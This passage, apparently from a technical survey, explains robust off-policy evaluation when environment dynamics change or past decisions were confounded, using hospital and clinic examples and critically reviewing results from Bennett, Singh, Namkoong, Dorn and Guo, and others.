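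A change of this size is hard to notice day by day. Its KL divergence is about 0.004 per patient-day, so it typically takes about 500 patient-days of records for the likelihood ratio to reach 7 to 1 in favour of the new rate. But the change can easily reverse a decision. If the incumbent policy has a daily death rate of 1.5%, 47% of its patients survive 50 days. With a daily death rate of 1%, the candidate's 50-day survival rate is more than 13 percentage points higher, but that lead disappears if its daily death rate rises to 1.5% and the incumbent's stays the same.

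For discounted rewards between 0 and r_max, there is a general limit on the damage. Let ε be the largest total change, summed over next states, in the transition probabilities for any state and action. The policy's value then changes by at most

γ ε r_max / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the change occurs at every step, and the other because each altered step affects all later rewards. Their product is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 2,500 at γ = 0.98.

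### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set. Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* set out the standard theory in 2005. For each state s and action a, the analyst specifies a set U(s, a) of possible distributions for the next state. The robust value of a fixed policy π is its lowest value over all environments whose transition probabilities come from these sets.

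The robust Bellman equation computes this value:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′) ].

It is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum added, and its solution is the robust value. If TV denotes the right side, then changing V by at most ε in every state changes TV by at most γε. Applying T repeatedly from any starting point therefore converges to a single solution, V⁻.

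In any environment in the set, the policy's value V_P satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for that environment. Replacing the environment's transition probabilities with the minimising ones cannot raise the right side, so TV_P ≤ V_P. Applying T repeatedly never raises the result, which converges to V⁻, so V⁻ ≤ V_P. V⁻ is therefore a lower bound on the policy's value in every environment in the set.

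Some environment reaches this floor. To construct it, we choose, for each state and action, the distribution that attains the minimum when V = V⁻. Together these distributions make up one environment. V⁻ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for that environment, so V⁻ is the policy's value there.

The hospital can do the same calculation over a fixed number of days, without discounting. Suppose daily survival may be anything from 98% to 100%. A living patient has a value of 1 when no days are left. Each additional day multiplies the worst-case value by 0.98, so the robust value with 50 days left is 0.364.

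With a finite number of states, an analyst can estimate the transition probabilities by counting records and then iterate the equation until V stops changing. Singh and colleagues say each iteration takes only a factor of log|S| more computation than the ordinary method, where |S| is the number of states. They also state that, given at least n records of every state and action, the error in the robust value shrinks like 1/√n. Their printed proof doesn't establish this, because it ends with a term proportional to √(2δ), where δ is the KL radius. That term doesn't shrink as n grows, and it is missing from the theorem. The rate may still be right, but proving it would take a different argument.

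### A separate worst case for every state

The last step of the derivation combined the worst distribution for each state and action into one environment, and assumed that this environment belongs to the uncertainty set. This assumption, called rectangularity, means that the choice of distribution for one state and action never restricts the choice for another. For example, if a state has two actions, each with two possible distributions for the next state, a rectangular set contains all four combinations.

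Rectangularity makes the calculation manageable because the minimisation in the robust Bellman equation can be done separately for each state. With 1,440 states, one action in each and two possible distributions per action, there are 2¹⁴⁴⁰ environments, a number with more than 400 digits, but each iteration requires only 1,440 small minimisations.

The drawback is that the worst environment may be one that no real cause could produce. Suppose each patient spends 25 days on one ward and 25 on another, and the two wards share an extra nurse. If the nurse divides her time equally, daily survival is 99% on both wards. If she works on only one, survival is 100% there and 98% on the other. However she divides her time, between 60.3% and 60.5% of patients survive all 50 days. But a rectangular set that allows 98% on each ward also allows 98% on both at once, which gives a robust value of 36.4%,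 even though this could happen only if the nurse worked on neither ward.

If the shared cause were a power failure that lowered survival on both wards at once, the rectangular worst case could actually happen, and assuming rectangularity wouldn't make the lower bound any looser. When the harmful changes can't happen together, the robust Bellman equation still gives a valid lower bound, since the first half of the derivation doesn't use rectangularity, but the bound may be much too low.

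Alternatively, the hospital could describe the cause directly by listing the possible rotas, evaluating the policy under each one by ordinary methods, and taking the lowest value. This works for a few causes, but ten causes with 20 settings each give about 10 trillion combinations, and a local search may stop at a value that isn't the lowest. For general uncertainty sets the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

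*Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2023) takes an intermediate approach, building all the transition probabilities from a limited number of shared factors that can vary. The analyst then has to know how each factor affects each transition probability. A weaker assumption allows changes to be linked across actions within a state, but not across states. This link makes no difference when evaluating a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because the policy's value doesn't depend on the other actions.

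The analyst can also limit how often the change occurs. If daily survival can drop to 98% on at most ten of the 50 days, the robust value is 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or 54.7%. The robust Bellman equation can handle this limit if the state also includes how many more bad days are allowed, which multiplies the number of states by 11.

### Limiting the change in each transition

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the robust value from a log when there are too many states to list. Their uncertainty set allows the probability density of each next state to change by at most a factor Λ in either direction:

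1/Λ ≤ U(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ≤ Λ.

P is the logged environment, and U is a changed environment. The analyst chooses Λ, which may differ between states and actions. The uncertainty set is rectangular, and the reward for each state and action stays fixed.

The minimum in the robust Bellman equation now has a simple form. Every next state must keep at least 1/Λ of its original probability, which leaves a share of 1 − 1/Λ to move around. The worst environment gives this share to the next states with the lowest values, until each is Λ times as likely as before. It runs out after covering the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes. The minimum is therefore

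(1/Λ) × average value + (1 − 1/Λ) × average value over the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes.

At Λ = 2, this is half the ordinary average plus half the average over the worst third. In the hospital, deaths are 1% of daily outcomes, so they make up 3% of the worst third. If a living patient has value v, the minimum is 0.5 × 0.99v + 0.5 × 0.97v = 0.98v. So Λ = 2 allows the daily death rate to double, which gives a robust value of 36.4% over 50 days. At Λ = 4, the robust value is 13%.

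These bounds are sharp, the tightest that the transition data and the chosen Λ allow. In the hospital, an environment with 98% daily survival is in the set, so a higher floor would be false. The bounds can also account for some kinds of hidden confounding in the records.

Estimating them is hard even if the candidate policy itself produced the log. In the worst environment the policy would reach bad states more often, and the log may contain few visits to those states. The estimator works as follows:

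1. Split the log into several parts. For each part, fit the functions in steps 2 to 4 on the remaining records.
2. Estimate the worst-case value. Start with v = 0. In each round, fit a threshold β(s, a), below which the value of the next state falls with probability τ = 1/(1 + Λ). Then fit a function q(s, a) by regression to the target y = r + γ[ v(s′)/Λ + (1 − 1/Λ)(β + min(0, v(s′) − β)/τ) ]. Average q over the candidate's actions to get the next v.
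3. Compare v(s′) with β(s, a) for each recorded transition. In the worst environment, next states at or below the threshold are Λ times as likely as in the log, and the others are 1/Λ times as likely.
4. Use these factors to estimate w(s, a), which is how often the candidate would visit each state and action in the worst environment, relative to the log.
5. For each record in the part set aside, compute (1 − γ) × the average of v over starting states, plus w(s, a) × (y − q(s, a)). The average over all records is the estimate.

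The factor 1 − γ puts the value on a scale from 0 to 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. In large samples, subtracting 1.64 standard errors gives a 95% lower confidence bound that allows for both sampling error and the changes in the set.

Errors in q would directly affect an estimate based on q alone. In the combined estimator, errors in the fitted functions contribute only through the product of the errors in w and q, plus the squares of the largest errors in q and β. If all of these errors shrink faster than n^(-1/4), the estimate reaches the minimum variance, as the localized estimator does for one-step decisions. This protection is weaker than ordinary double robustness, because q also determines which next states count as bad, so a correct w can't compensate for a badly wrong q.

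Some mistakes can only make the floor too low. If q is correct, the estimate settles at or below the true robust value even when w and β are wrong. The same holds if q solves the Bellman equation for the wrong threshold β, because the correct β gives the highest average target in step 2. But if q is wrong because the regression can't represent the true function, the floor can also be too high.

### Tests of the estimator

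Bennett and colleagues first tried the method on a simple control problem. The state is a number from 0 to 5, and rewards are higher near 0. One action pulls the state back towards 0 at a small cost, and the other lets it drift. Lower states are always better, so the worst environment is easy to work out and the true robust value is known. In each of ten replications they used 20,000 transitions, half to fit the functions and half to compute the estimate. These are the typical errors (the square roots of the mean squared errors they report):

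| Λ | q alone | w alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 0.079 | 0.229 | 0.076 |

The combined estimator has the lowest error in every row, but its advantage over q alone is large only at Λ = 1, where the environment doesn't change. At higher Λ, the difference in mean squared error is less than one standard deviation. The errors of 0.06 to 0.09 are also substantial on a scale from 0 to 1. Bennett and colleagues fitted the functions five times on each data set and reported the 80th percentile of the five estimates, because poorly optimised fits gave estimates that were too low. This raises the reported estimate, which is risky when it is meant to be a lower bound.

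The second test used a sepsis treatment simulator that other researchers had fitted to intensive care records. The simulator has 46 measurements per patient and 24 actions. The reward was 1 for recovery, 0 for death and 0.5 for each step in between. With no change allowed, the combined estimator gave a median estimate of 0.532, which matched the true value, while q alone gave 0.546.

At higher Λ, there was no true value to compare the estimates with. The combined estimate was 0.515 at Λ = 2 and 0.338 at Λ = 4. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the policy is fairly insensitive to changes of size Λ = 2, and that Λ = 4 implies very high mortality. The first conclusion is doubtful. The combined estimate's drop from 0.532 at Λ = 1 to 0.515 at Λ = 2 is smaller than the spread between repeated runs, and the estimate from q alone dropped much further, from 0.546 to 0.454. The estimate from w alone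 rose from 0.386 to 0.534, even though enlarging the set can't raise a true worst-case value.

### Sepsis with all features changing, or only glucose

Singh and colleagues extend ROPE to sequences by having the expert name the state features whose dynamics may change. The remaining features behave as they did in the logged data, given the current state, the action and the new values of the named features. The uncertainty sets are still rectangular, but smaller.

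They tested this on a different sepsis simulator with 1,440 states, which combine four vital signs with diabetic status. The actions are combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward is +1 for discharge and −1 for death. Diabetics made up 20% of the simulated patients, and their glucose fluctuates more. The concern was that a new hospital could have a different share of diabetics and different glucose fluctuations. The probability of any next state, or of any next value of the named feature, could rise to at most 1.25 times its value in the data.

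| What may change | Mean estimated value | Standard deviation over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.037 | 0.008 |
| All features | −0.939 | 0.006 |
| Only glucose dynamics | −0.662 | 0.148 |

Singh and colleagues describe the falls as 21-fold and 14-fold in their text, but their table gives ratios of about 25 and 18. All these ratios mean little because the starting value is close to zero. The value falls by 0.90 and 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. No policy can score below minus its death rate, so at least 94% of patients die in the first worst case and at least 66% in the second.

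The limit of 1.25 applies at every step, so the changes can multiply. Over 20 steps, the longest run in the data, a particular sequence of states could become up to 1.25²⁰ (about 87) times as likely. Naming one feature helped, but the resulting floor would still rule out almost any treatment policy.

The experiment also didn't check whether the higher floor is more accurate, because Singh and colleagues didn't compare either estimate with the policy's value in a simulator with changed glucose dynamics. The policy they evaluated had also generated the evaluation data, so all the importance weights equalled 1 and the test didn't involve the usual difficulty of judging one policy from another's records. In a second simulation, an agent on a grid had to avoid a cliff, and one of the two state features was random noise. Excluding the noise from the uncertainty set reduced the fall in value only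 from 27.4% to 24.6%.

Starting from the whole sequence may make it easier to choose a per-step limit. Suppose doctors think the hospital's 50-day survival rate could fall from 60.5% to 50%, but no further. Daily survival is then at least 0.5^(1/50), or 98.6%, so the daily death rate can be at most about 1.4 times its logged level. A limit of Λ = 2, chosen because doubling seemed cautious, would have allowed 50-day survival to fall to 36.4%.

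### Training policies for changed dynamics

The methods of Bennett and Singh evaluate an existing policy, while much recent work on changed dynamics trains new ones. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, consider a robot that has few records of its own and many from an imperfect simulator, and whose parts may wear out after training. They trained a policy for a simulated hopping robot with an existing method, then altered how the robot moved. The policy lost 40.9% of its performance under medium changes and 72.4% under hard ones. The losses were greater with only a tenth of the target robot's data.

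Their own algorithm applies a robust Bellman equation only to the simulator's records. In its theoretical form, it replaces each recorded next state with the worst one nearby. They prove that the value learned in training is no higher than the policy's true value under sufficiently small changes. The proof requires the neighbourhood of each simulated next state to contain every next state possible on the real robot. The practical algorithm replaces that neighbourhood with predictions from several fitted models, so the condition isn't guaranteed to hold.

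Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity*, estimate transition probabilities from logs and use them to choose actions with low estimated cost. "Without stationarity" means the mix of states, actions and contexts may drift while the log is being collected, but a single transition rule applies throughout, given the recorded context. The method could handle a patient population that gradually gets sicker, but not a treatment that stops working for reasons the context doesn't record.

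The broadest comparison so far also concerns training. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 robust, on simulated locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. They then fixed the policies and ran them under 220 perturbations, including changes to the dynamics, the observations and the timing of actions. The scores come from these runs, so they don't show whether a floor computed from a log would have held.

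The robust algorithms did better on average at all four levels of severity. Their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where fixed reference returns for each task mark 0 and 100. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew. The kind of change an algorithm was designed for didn't reliably predict where it did best. For example, an algorithm designed for disturbed observations also had the best results when the disturbance affected actions.

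Chen and colleagues combined several kinds of change in two tasks. Among the single changes, changes to the dynamics lowered scores the most. The combination lowered them further, and the best algorithm trained by interaction and the best trained from fixed data both fell below half their normal scores.

Robust algorithms that could interact with a simulator during training often performed much better than the standard algorithms they were built from. Most robust algorithms that learned from fixed data performed about the same as their standard versions. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed data may cover too few of the tested changes, and that these algorithms are already cautious about actions the data don't support. A hospital that can't let an algorithm practise on patients and has no trustworthy simulator would have to rely on algorithms that learn from fixed data.

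## Past decisions made for unrecorded reasons

The robust methods for changed environments mostly assume that the log describes the old environment correctly, but it may not if the people who made the decisions acted on something they didn't record.

Suppose the clinic's staff sometimes overrode the coin. Half of the 1,000 patients looked strong and half looked frail, and the staff gave A to 300 of the strong and 200 of the frail. The records show that 500 patients received each treatment, but not how any patient looked. If 90% of strong patients and 40% of frail ones recover on A, then 270 + 80 = 350 of the patients on A recovered, as in the log. If everyone received A, 450 strong patients and 200 frail ones would recover, so the candidate's true value is 0.65, not 0.70.

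This is hidden confounding, and none of the standard estimators corrects for it. Weighting gives 0.70 because the recorded propensity is one half, and an outcome model gives 0.70 because it learns from the same patients. The doubly robust estimator also gives 0.70, no matter how many records there are.

When the environment changes, the log still describes the old clinic accurately but not the new one. With hidden confounding, the log also misrepresents the old clinic, so the estimate would be wrong even if nothing changed. Liao and colleagues point out that the deployed policy uses only the recorded facts, so the hidden factor no longer influences the action. The clinic could remove the confounding by enforcing the coin flip or recording how patients looked, but neither remedy would protect it against a resistant infection next year.

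Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, describe how undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis. These patients get antibiotics later and are also sicker to begin with. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions intensive care doctors who base decisions on a patient's appearance, and suggests using recorded illnesses as a rough proxy for frailty. Namkoong and colleagues note that even technology firms' automated policies depend on features nobody logs.

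### A limit on the hidden influence

With no limit on the confounding, the log only narrows the value of "A for everyone" to between 0.35 and 0.85. Half the patients received B, and their recovery rate on A could have been anything from 0 to 1.

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, sets a limit. Write e(x) for the recorded probability of receiving A in context x, and e₀(x, u) for the true probability once the unrecorded factor u is taken into account. The model assumes that

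1/Λ ≤ [e₀(x, u) / (1 − e₀(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

So knowing u can change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ. At Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. For the clinic's coin, Λ = 1.5 allows true probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, which just covers the staff who favoured strong patients. (In Bennett and colleagues' sets, Λ limited changes in transition probabilities instead.)

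*A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) describes the resulting calculation as a worst case over an uncertainty set, which here contains possible explanations of the old decisions.

In the clinic, the only unknown is how the patients on B would have done on A. By Bayes' rule, any given outcome on A can be at most Λ times as common among them as among the patients who got A, and must be at least 1/Λ times as common. This is the same kind of limit that Bennett and colleagues place on next states, so the worst case has the same form:

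(1/Λ) × average outcome on A + (1 − 1/Λ) × average over the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes on A.

At Λ = 1.5, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the tail is the worst 40%. In group 1, the tail consists of the 25% of the group's patients who failed and another 15% who recovered, so its recovery rate is 0.375. In group 2, where half the patients failed, the tail contains only failures.

| | Recovery of patients who got A | Lowest recovery on A of patients who got B | Lowest value of giving A to all |
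|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| Group 2 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| All patients | 0.70 | 0.567 | 0.633 |

The bound of 0.633 is sharp, meaning no valid bound can be higher, because a clinic that attains it could have produced exactly the same records. In one such clinic, half of each group looks strong, and the staff give A to 60% of strong patients and 40% of frail ones. In group 1, all the strong patients and 37.5% of the frail ones recover on A. In group 2, 83% of the strong patients and none of the frail ones do.

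For Λ between 1 and 3, the lower bound is 0.75 − 0.1Λ + 0.05/Λ. The incumbent's value needs no such correction because it is the average outcome in the log, 0.60, which already includes the effect of the overrides. The lower bound equals the incumbent's value at Λ ≈ 1.78, which corresponds to staff giving A to 64% of one kind of patient and 36% of another. At that point, patients given B would have recovered half the time on A, as often as they did on B.

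Sampling error comes on top of this. With 1,000 records, a 95% lower bound on the 0.633 is about 0.595.

A changed mix of patients also makes the candidate more vulnerable to confounding. If the nursing home brings group 2 to 50% of patients, the lower bound at Λ = 1.5 is 0.55 and the break-even Λ falls to 1.15. The candidate passes when tested for either problem alone (its value is 0.625 with the nursing home and no confounding), but it fails when tested for both together.

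### Why the groups matter

If the clinic ignored the groups and applied the formula to all patients at once, it would get only 0.625 at Λ = 1.5. The pooled worst case puts the maximum weight on every failure, and group 2 has more than its share of failures. The reweighted population would therefore be at least 20.8% group 2, but the intake records show 20%, so the pooled calculation includes explanations that the clinic's data rule out.

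Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, find this weakness in an influential method that Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya published in 2019. That method finds the lowest self-normalised estimate over all weights that Λ allows, without requiring even the pooled weights to average to the right total. In the clinic, the three calculations compare as follows:

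| Calculation | Lower bound at Λ = 1.5 | Break-even Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Any weights within the limit | 0.609 | 1.56 |
| Weights must have the right total overall | 0.625 | 1.67 |
| Weights must have the right total in each group | 0.633 | 1.78 |

If the doctors thought that Λ could be as high as 1.7, only the last calculation would support switching to A.

These requirements are easy to impose with two groups, but with many continuous covariates there are infinitely many of them, because the true weights must reproduce the average of every function of the recorded facts. Dorn and Guo prove that a single requirement is enough. It uses a conditional quantile of the outcome, the cutoff for the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes in each context. In large samples, a bad estimate of this cutoff can only widen the interval. Their theory for the estimator assumes continuous outcomes, though the formula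 for the sharp bounds also covers yes-or-no outcomes like the clinic's.

The gain can be large when the records predict outcomes well. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, treatment appears to be assigned by a fair coin flip, and the outcome is a recorded covariate plus standard normal noise. At Λ = 2, the sharp interval for the average outcome under treatment is about ±0.27, however much the covariate varies. The older interval widens as the covariate varies more, and is more than three times as wide as the sharp one when the covariate's standard deviation is 3.

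### Confounding at every visit

Over a sequence of decisions, even mild favouritism can badly bias the estimates. Suppose half of patients are strong and half are frail. Strong patients always recover and frail ones never do, whatever the treatment. Each patient makes ten visits, and at each visit the staff give A to 60% of strong patients and 40% of frail ones. Among patients who get A all ten times, the strong outnumber the frail by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Ordinary off-policy evaluation then estimates a recovery rate of 98% for "always A" and 2% for "always B", when both are 50%. With only one visit, the estimates would be 60% and 40%.

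Namkoong and colleagues use an example like this to argue that evaluation is almost always unreliable when confounding can affect every decision. They then study cases where confounding affects only one decision, at a known step. For example, an expert may make the first choice on instinct, and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements.

Their limit, Γ, differs from Λ because it compares any two patients with identical records. If staff give A to 60% of strong patients and 40% of frail ones, Λ = 1.5 but Γ = 1.5² = 2.25.

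To compute a lower bound, they apply ordinary importance weights to the unconfounded decisions. At the confounded decision, they use the recorded outcomes for the share of patients who received a given action, and a pessimistic prediction for the rest. The prediction comes from a regression in which errors count Γ times as much when the outcome falls below the prediction. For group 1 at Γ = 2.25, this prediction would be 0.57 instead of 0.75. A naive alternative divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ, ignoring that probabilities must sum to one.

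They tested the method on a sepsis simulator like the one Singh and colleagues used, with at most five steps per patient. The policies they compared differed only in the first antibiotic decision and then acted optimally. In the logs, patients with a hidden tendency to improve were more likely to get antibiotics at the first step, which made early antibiotics look better than they were. With Γ = 2 in the simulated data, the naive intervals were too wide to rank the policies, while the new intervals correctly showed that early antibiotics were better.

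With Γ = 5 in the data, the new method supported early antibiotics up to an assumed Γ of 5.6, while the naive method supported them only up to 1.75. A Γ of 5.6 corresponds to staff giving antibiotics to 70% of one kind of patient and 30% of another, and a Γ of 1.75 to 57% and 43%.

A second simulation, based on a randomised trial, modelled speech therapy for children with autism who speak very little. The adaptive policy starts with a therapist and adds a speech device at week 12 for children who respond slowly. The alternative uses the device throughout. In the simulated logs, clinicians gave the scarce devices at week 12 to children they expected to benefit. In one version, the adaptive policy was actually worse but ordinary evaluation rated it higher. The robust bound at Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent lead. The adaptive policy was better in another version,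 and the method confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2.

When Namkoong and colleagues generated data with no confounding, the adaptive policy's lead held only up to Γ = 2.78 (1.32 with the naive bound), compared with 4.2 for the confounded data. Confounding can raise this figure by inflating a policy's apparent lead, since a bigger lead takes more confounding to explain away. A high break-even Γ therefore isn't evidence that the log is free of confounding.

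Both simulations suited the method, because the confounding was confined to one decision and the analyst knew which one. An analyst can't confirm this from a hospital's log. Namkoong and colleagues also found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps, and that their approach can't solve the harder optimisation problem that comes from allowing even two to five confounded decisions.

### Passing moods and lasting traits

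How much damage repeated confounding can do depends on whether the hidden factor persists from visit to visit, as a patient's poverty usually does, or changes, as a doctor's mood may.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, study the long-run average reward when a hidden variable may confound every decision. They assume "memoryless" confounding, which means switching from the logging policy to the candidate changes how often a state occurs by the same factor for every value of the hidden variable. This holds if the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step. They say it also holds for traits fixed at the start, such as socio-economic status.

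That second claim doesn't hold in general. Suppose A leads to good health at the next visit 70% of the time and B 50% of the time, for strong and frail patients alike. If the staff give A to 60% of strong patients and 40% of frail ones, strong patients are in good health at 62% of visits and frail ones at 58%. Giving A to everyone raises both figures to 70%, a factor of 1.13 for strong patients and 1.21 for frail ones, so the assumption fails because the factors differ.

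Kallus and Zhou prove that the bounds are sharp under their assumptions. Checking whether one set of state frequencies fits the data is a linear program, but computing the lower bound requires finding the lowest value over all sets that fit, which is a nonconvex problem. They use a local search, so the reported lower bound may be higher than the true worst case.

Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, assumes outright that the hidden factor is drawn independently each period. The recorded states then form an ordinary Markov decision process with uncertain transition probabilities, so the robust Bellman equation gives a lower bound. If the logging policy took an action with probability π in some state, the true probability of each next state lies between

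π + (1 − π)/Λ and Λ + π(1 − Λ)

times the recorded one. Suppose doctors used the candidate's treatment on half of all patient-days in the hospital with 99% daily survival. At Λ = 1.5 the true daily death rate could be 1.25% instead of 1%, and 50-day survival could be 53% instead of 60.5%. This is a meaningful drop, but it is nothing like the 58-to-1 distortion that a lasting trait produced in ten visits.

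Experts can tighten the lower bound on the candidate's value further by also setting a limit on how much the hidden factor could affect what happens next. Bruns-Smith tested this on four small simulated problems. With a limit on treatment choices alone, the lower bound fell to the logging policy's value at Λ = 6 in one problem and at Λ below 3 in the other three. With an added limit that the hidden factor could change the odds of each next state by at most a factor of 2, the lower bound stayed above the logging policy's value in three of the four problems for every Λ tested, up to 10.

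Bruns-Smith then compared the bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues, using data with confounding only in the first step:

| Problem | Logging policy's value | Candidate's value, ignoring confounding | Namkoong and colleagues' floor | Bruns-Smith's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Mountain Car | −18.2 | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
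| Gridworld | −0.50 | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

The logging policy's values are approximate here because they come from the main experiments. Bruns-Smith's floor supports the candidate in three problems and Namkoong and colleagues' floor supports it in one. Bruns-Smith attributes the gap to the assumption of independent draws. Part of the gap may also arise because Namkoong and colleagues' method multiplies importance weights over as many as 20 steps and Bruns-Smith's doesn't.

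Bruns-Smith notes that oil price shocks may be roughly independent from one quarter to the next, but unrecorded medical variables are "almost always highly persistent". The tighter bounds are therefore least reliable in hospitals, where hidden confounding is a major worry. Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, extends the marginal sensitivity model to several periods and derives sharp and conservative bounds.

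### Guarantees for the next patient

All these bounds concern averages, and a policy with a good average can still produce a few very large losses. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) bounds the whole distribution of losses, where a loss is a negative reward. For any chosen probability 1 − α, the method gives a limit that the next case's loss will stay below with at least that probability. The guarantee holds at any sample size if the true odds of treatment are within a factor Λ of the modelled odds, which allows for both hidden confounding and errors in the propensity model.

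The method works as follows:

1. Split the log at random into two parts.
2. For every record, compute the lowest and highest importance weight that Λ allows.
3. Use the first part to find a value that the next case's weight is unlikely to exceed.
4. In the second part, give records with losses up to some limit their lowest weight and records with larger losses their highest. Add the value from step 3 to the total weight.
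5. Report the smallest limit at which the small losses make up the required share of the total, after allowing for the chance that step 3 was wrong.

At Λ = 1.5, applying this method to the clinic's log would guarantee that the next patient on A recovers with a probability of about 0.604. That probability averages over possible logs as well as patients, so the guarantee is weaker than a 95% bound on the policy's value. The method also doesn't use the requirement that the weights in each group have the right total. Even an unlimited log would give only 0.609, the first figure in the comparison above.

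In simulations where the true odds differed from the model by a factor of 2, the limits were valid whenever the assumed factor was at least 2. At an assumed factor of 3 they were quite conservative, and remained so with four times as much data. An ordinary weighted estimate of the loss distribution, which ignores confounding, gave invalid limits throughout.

Ek and colleagues also analysed survey data on seafood and blood mercury from 1,107 Americans. Among women, the estimated average under a high-seafood diet was about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guideline of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But the method could guarantee only that about 80% of women on that diet would stay below 8 if there was no hidden confounding, and about 50% at Λ = 3. For a low-seafood diet, the figure was about 95% in both cases. A decision based on the average alone could have missed this difference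 between the diets.

### How strong could the hidden factor be?

The break-even Λ of 1.78 is useful to the clinic only if someone can judge whether that much confounding is plausible. A common way to do this, called benchmarking, is to treat a recorded variable as if it were hidden and measure how much it changed the odds of treatment. Suppose the clinic had recorded who walked in unaided, and 55% of those patients got A compared with 45% of the others. Omitting that variable would correspond to Λ = 1.22. To reverse the decision, a hidden factor would have to shift the log odds of treatment almost three times as much.

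Benchmarking fails on the clinic's actual records, which contain only the patient's group. Exactly half of each group got A, so benchmarking gives Λ = 1, but the staff were favouring strong patients, which is a Λ of 1.5. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) argues more generally that benchmarks imply no bound on the actual confounder without a strong assumption that it resembles the recorded variables. People tend to record the variables they know are important, which is some reason to expect the others to matter less. This reason is weak for a doctor's overall impression, which nobody records because it is hard to put into a form.

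Benchmarking Λ also has technical problems. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), it requires assuming that leaving out the hidden factor causes the same worst-case error for an individual as leaving out the recorded one. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) gives an example in which informal benchmarking underestimates the bias even though the researcher correctly judges how the two factors compare in strength.

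*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) develops two more formal comparisons for studies that follow outcomes over time. One compares how much a hidden variable would add to the explanation of treatment and outcomes with how much a recorded variable adds. The other uses confounding visible before treatment began. The clinic could try something similar only if it had earlier outcomes for the same patients.

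A single Λ for all patients may also be the wrong measure. Suppose the staff always gave A to 1% of patients, for reasons they didn't record, and followed the coin for the rest. The odds of treatment for that 1% are infinite, so no finite Λ covers them, but they can bias A's estimated success rate by at most about one percentage point. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) relaxes the model to allow for such patients, including those whose true chance of treatment is 0 or 1. *Multivariate incremental effects for continuous treatments* (2026) limits the average strength of confounding instead of its maximum.

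*Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) argues for describing the hidden factor as a variable with a few possible values, because that is easier to reason about. In the clinic, that would mean asking doctors whether their colleagues could have given A to 60% of the strong patients and 40% of the frail, instead of asking about Λ = 1.5.

For one-step decisions, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives closed-form sharp bounds and doubly robust estimates of a policy's worst-case value. In a real application, its targeted recommendation stayed the same for Λ from 1.5 to 4. The paper calls the choice of Λ "an important yet unresolved issue". The exact choice matters less when a recommendation is this stable, but the clinic's preference for A reverses between Λ = 1.5 and Λ = 4.

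The choice becomes harder with several outcomes. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) shows that single-parameter methods may misjudge how sensitive a conclusion is when hidden factors affect some outcomes more than others. For example, a patient's apparent strength might strongly predict recovery at four weeks but barely predict relapse at twelve.

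## Language models and robot policies

A language model is a policy whose context is a prompt and whose action is a whole response. It generates the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. The importance weight of a response is therefore a product with one factor per token, like the weight for a patient with hundreds of visits.

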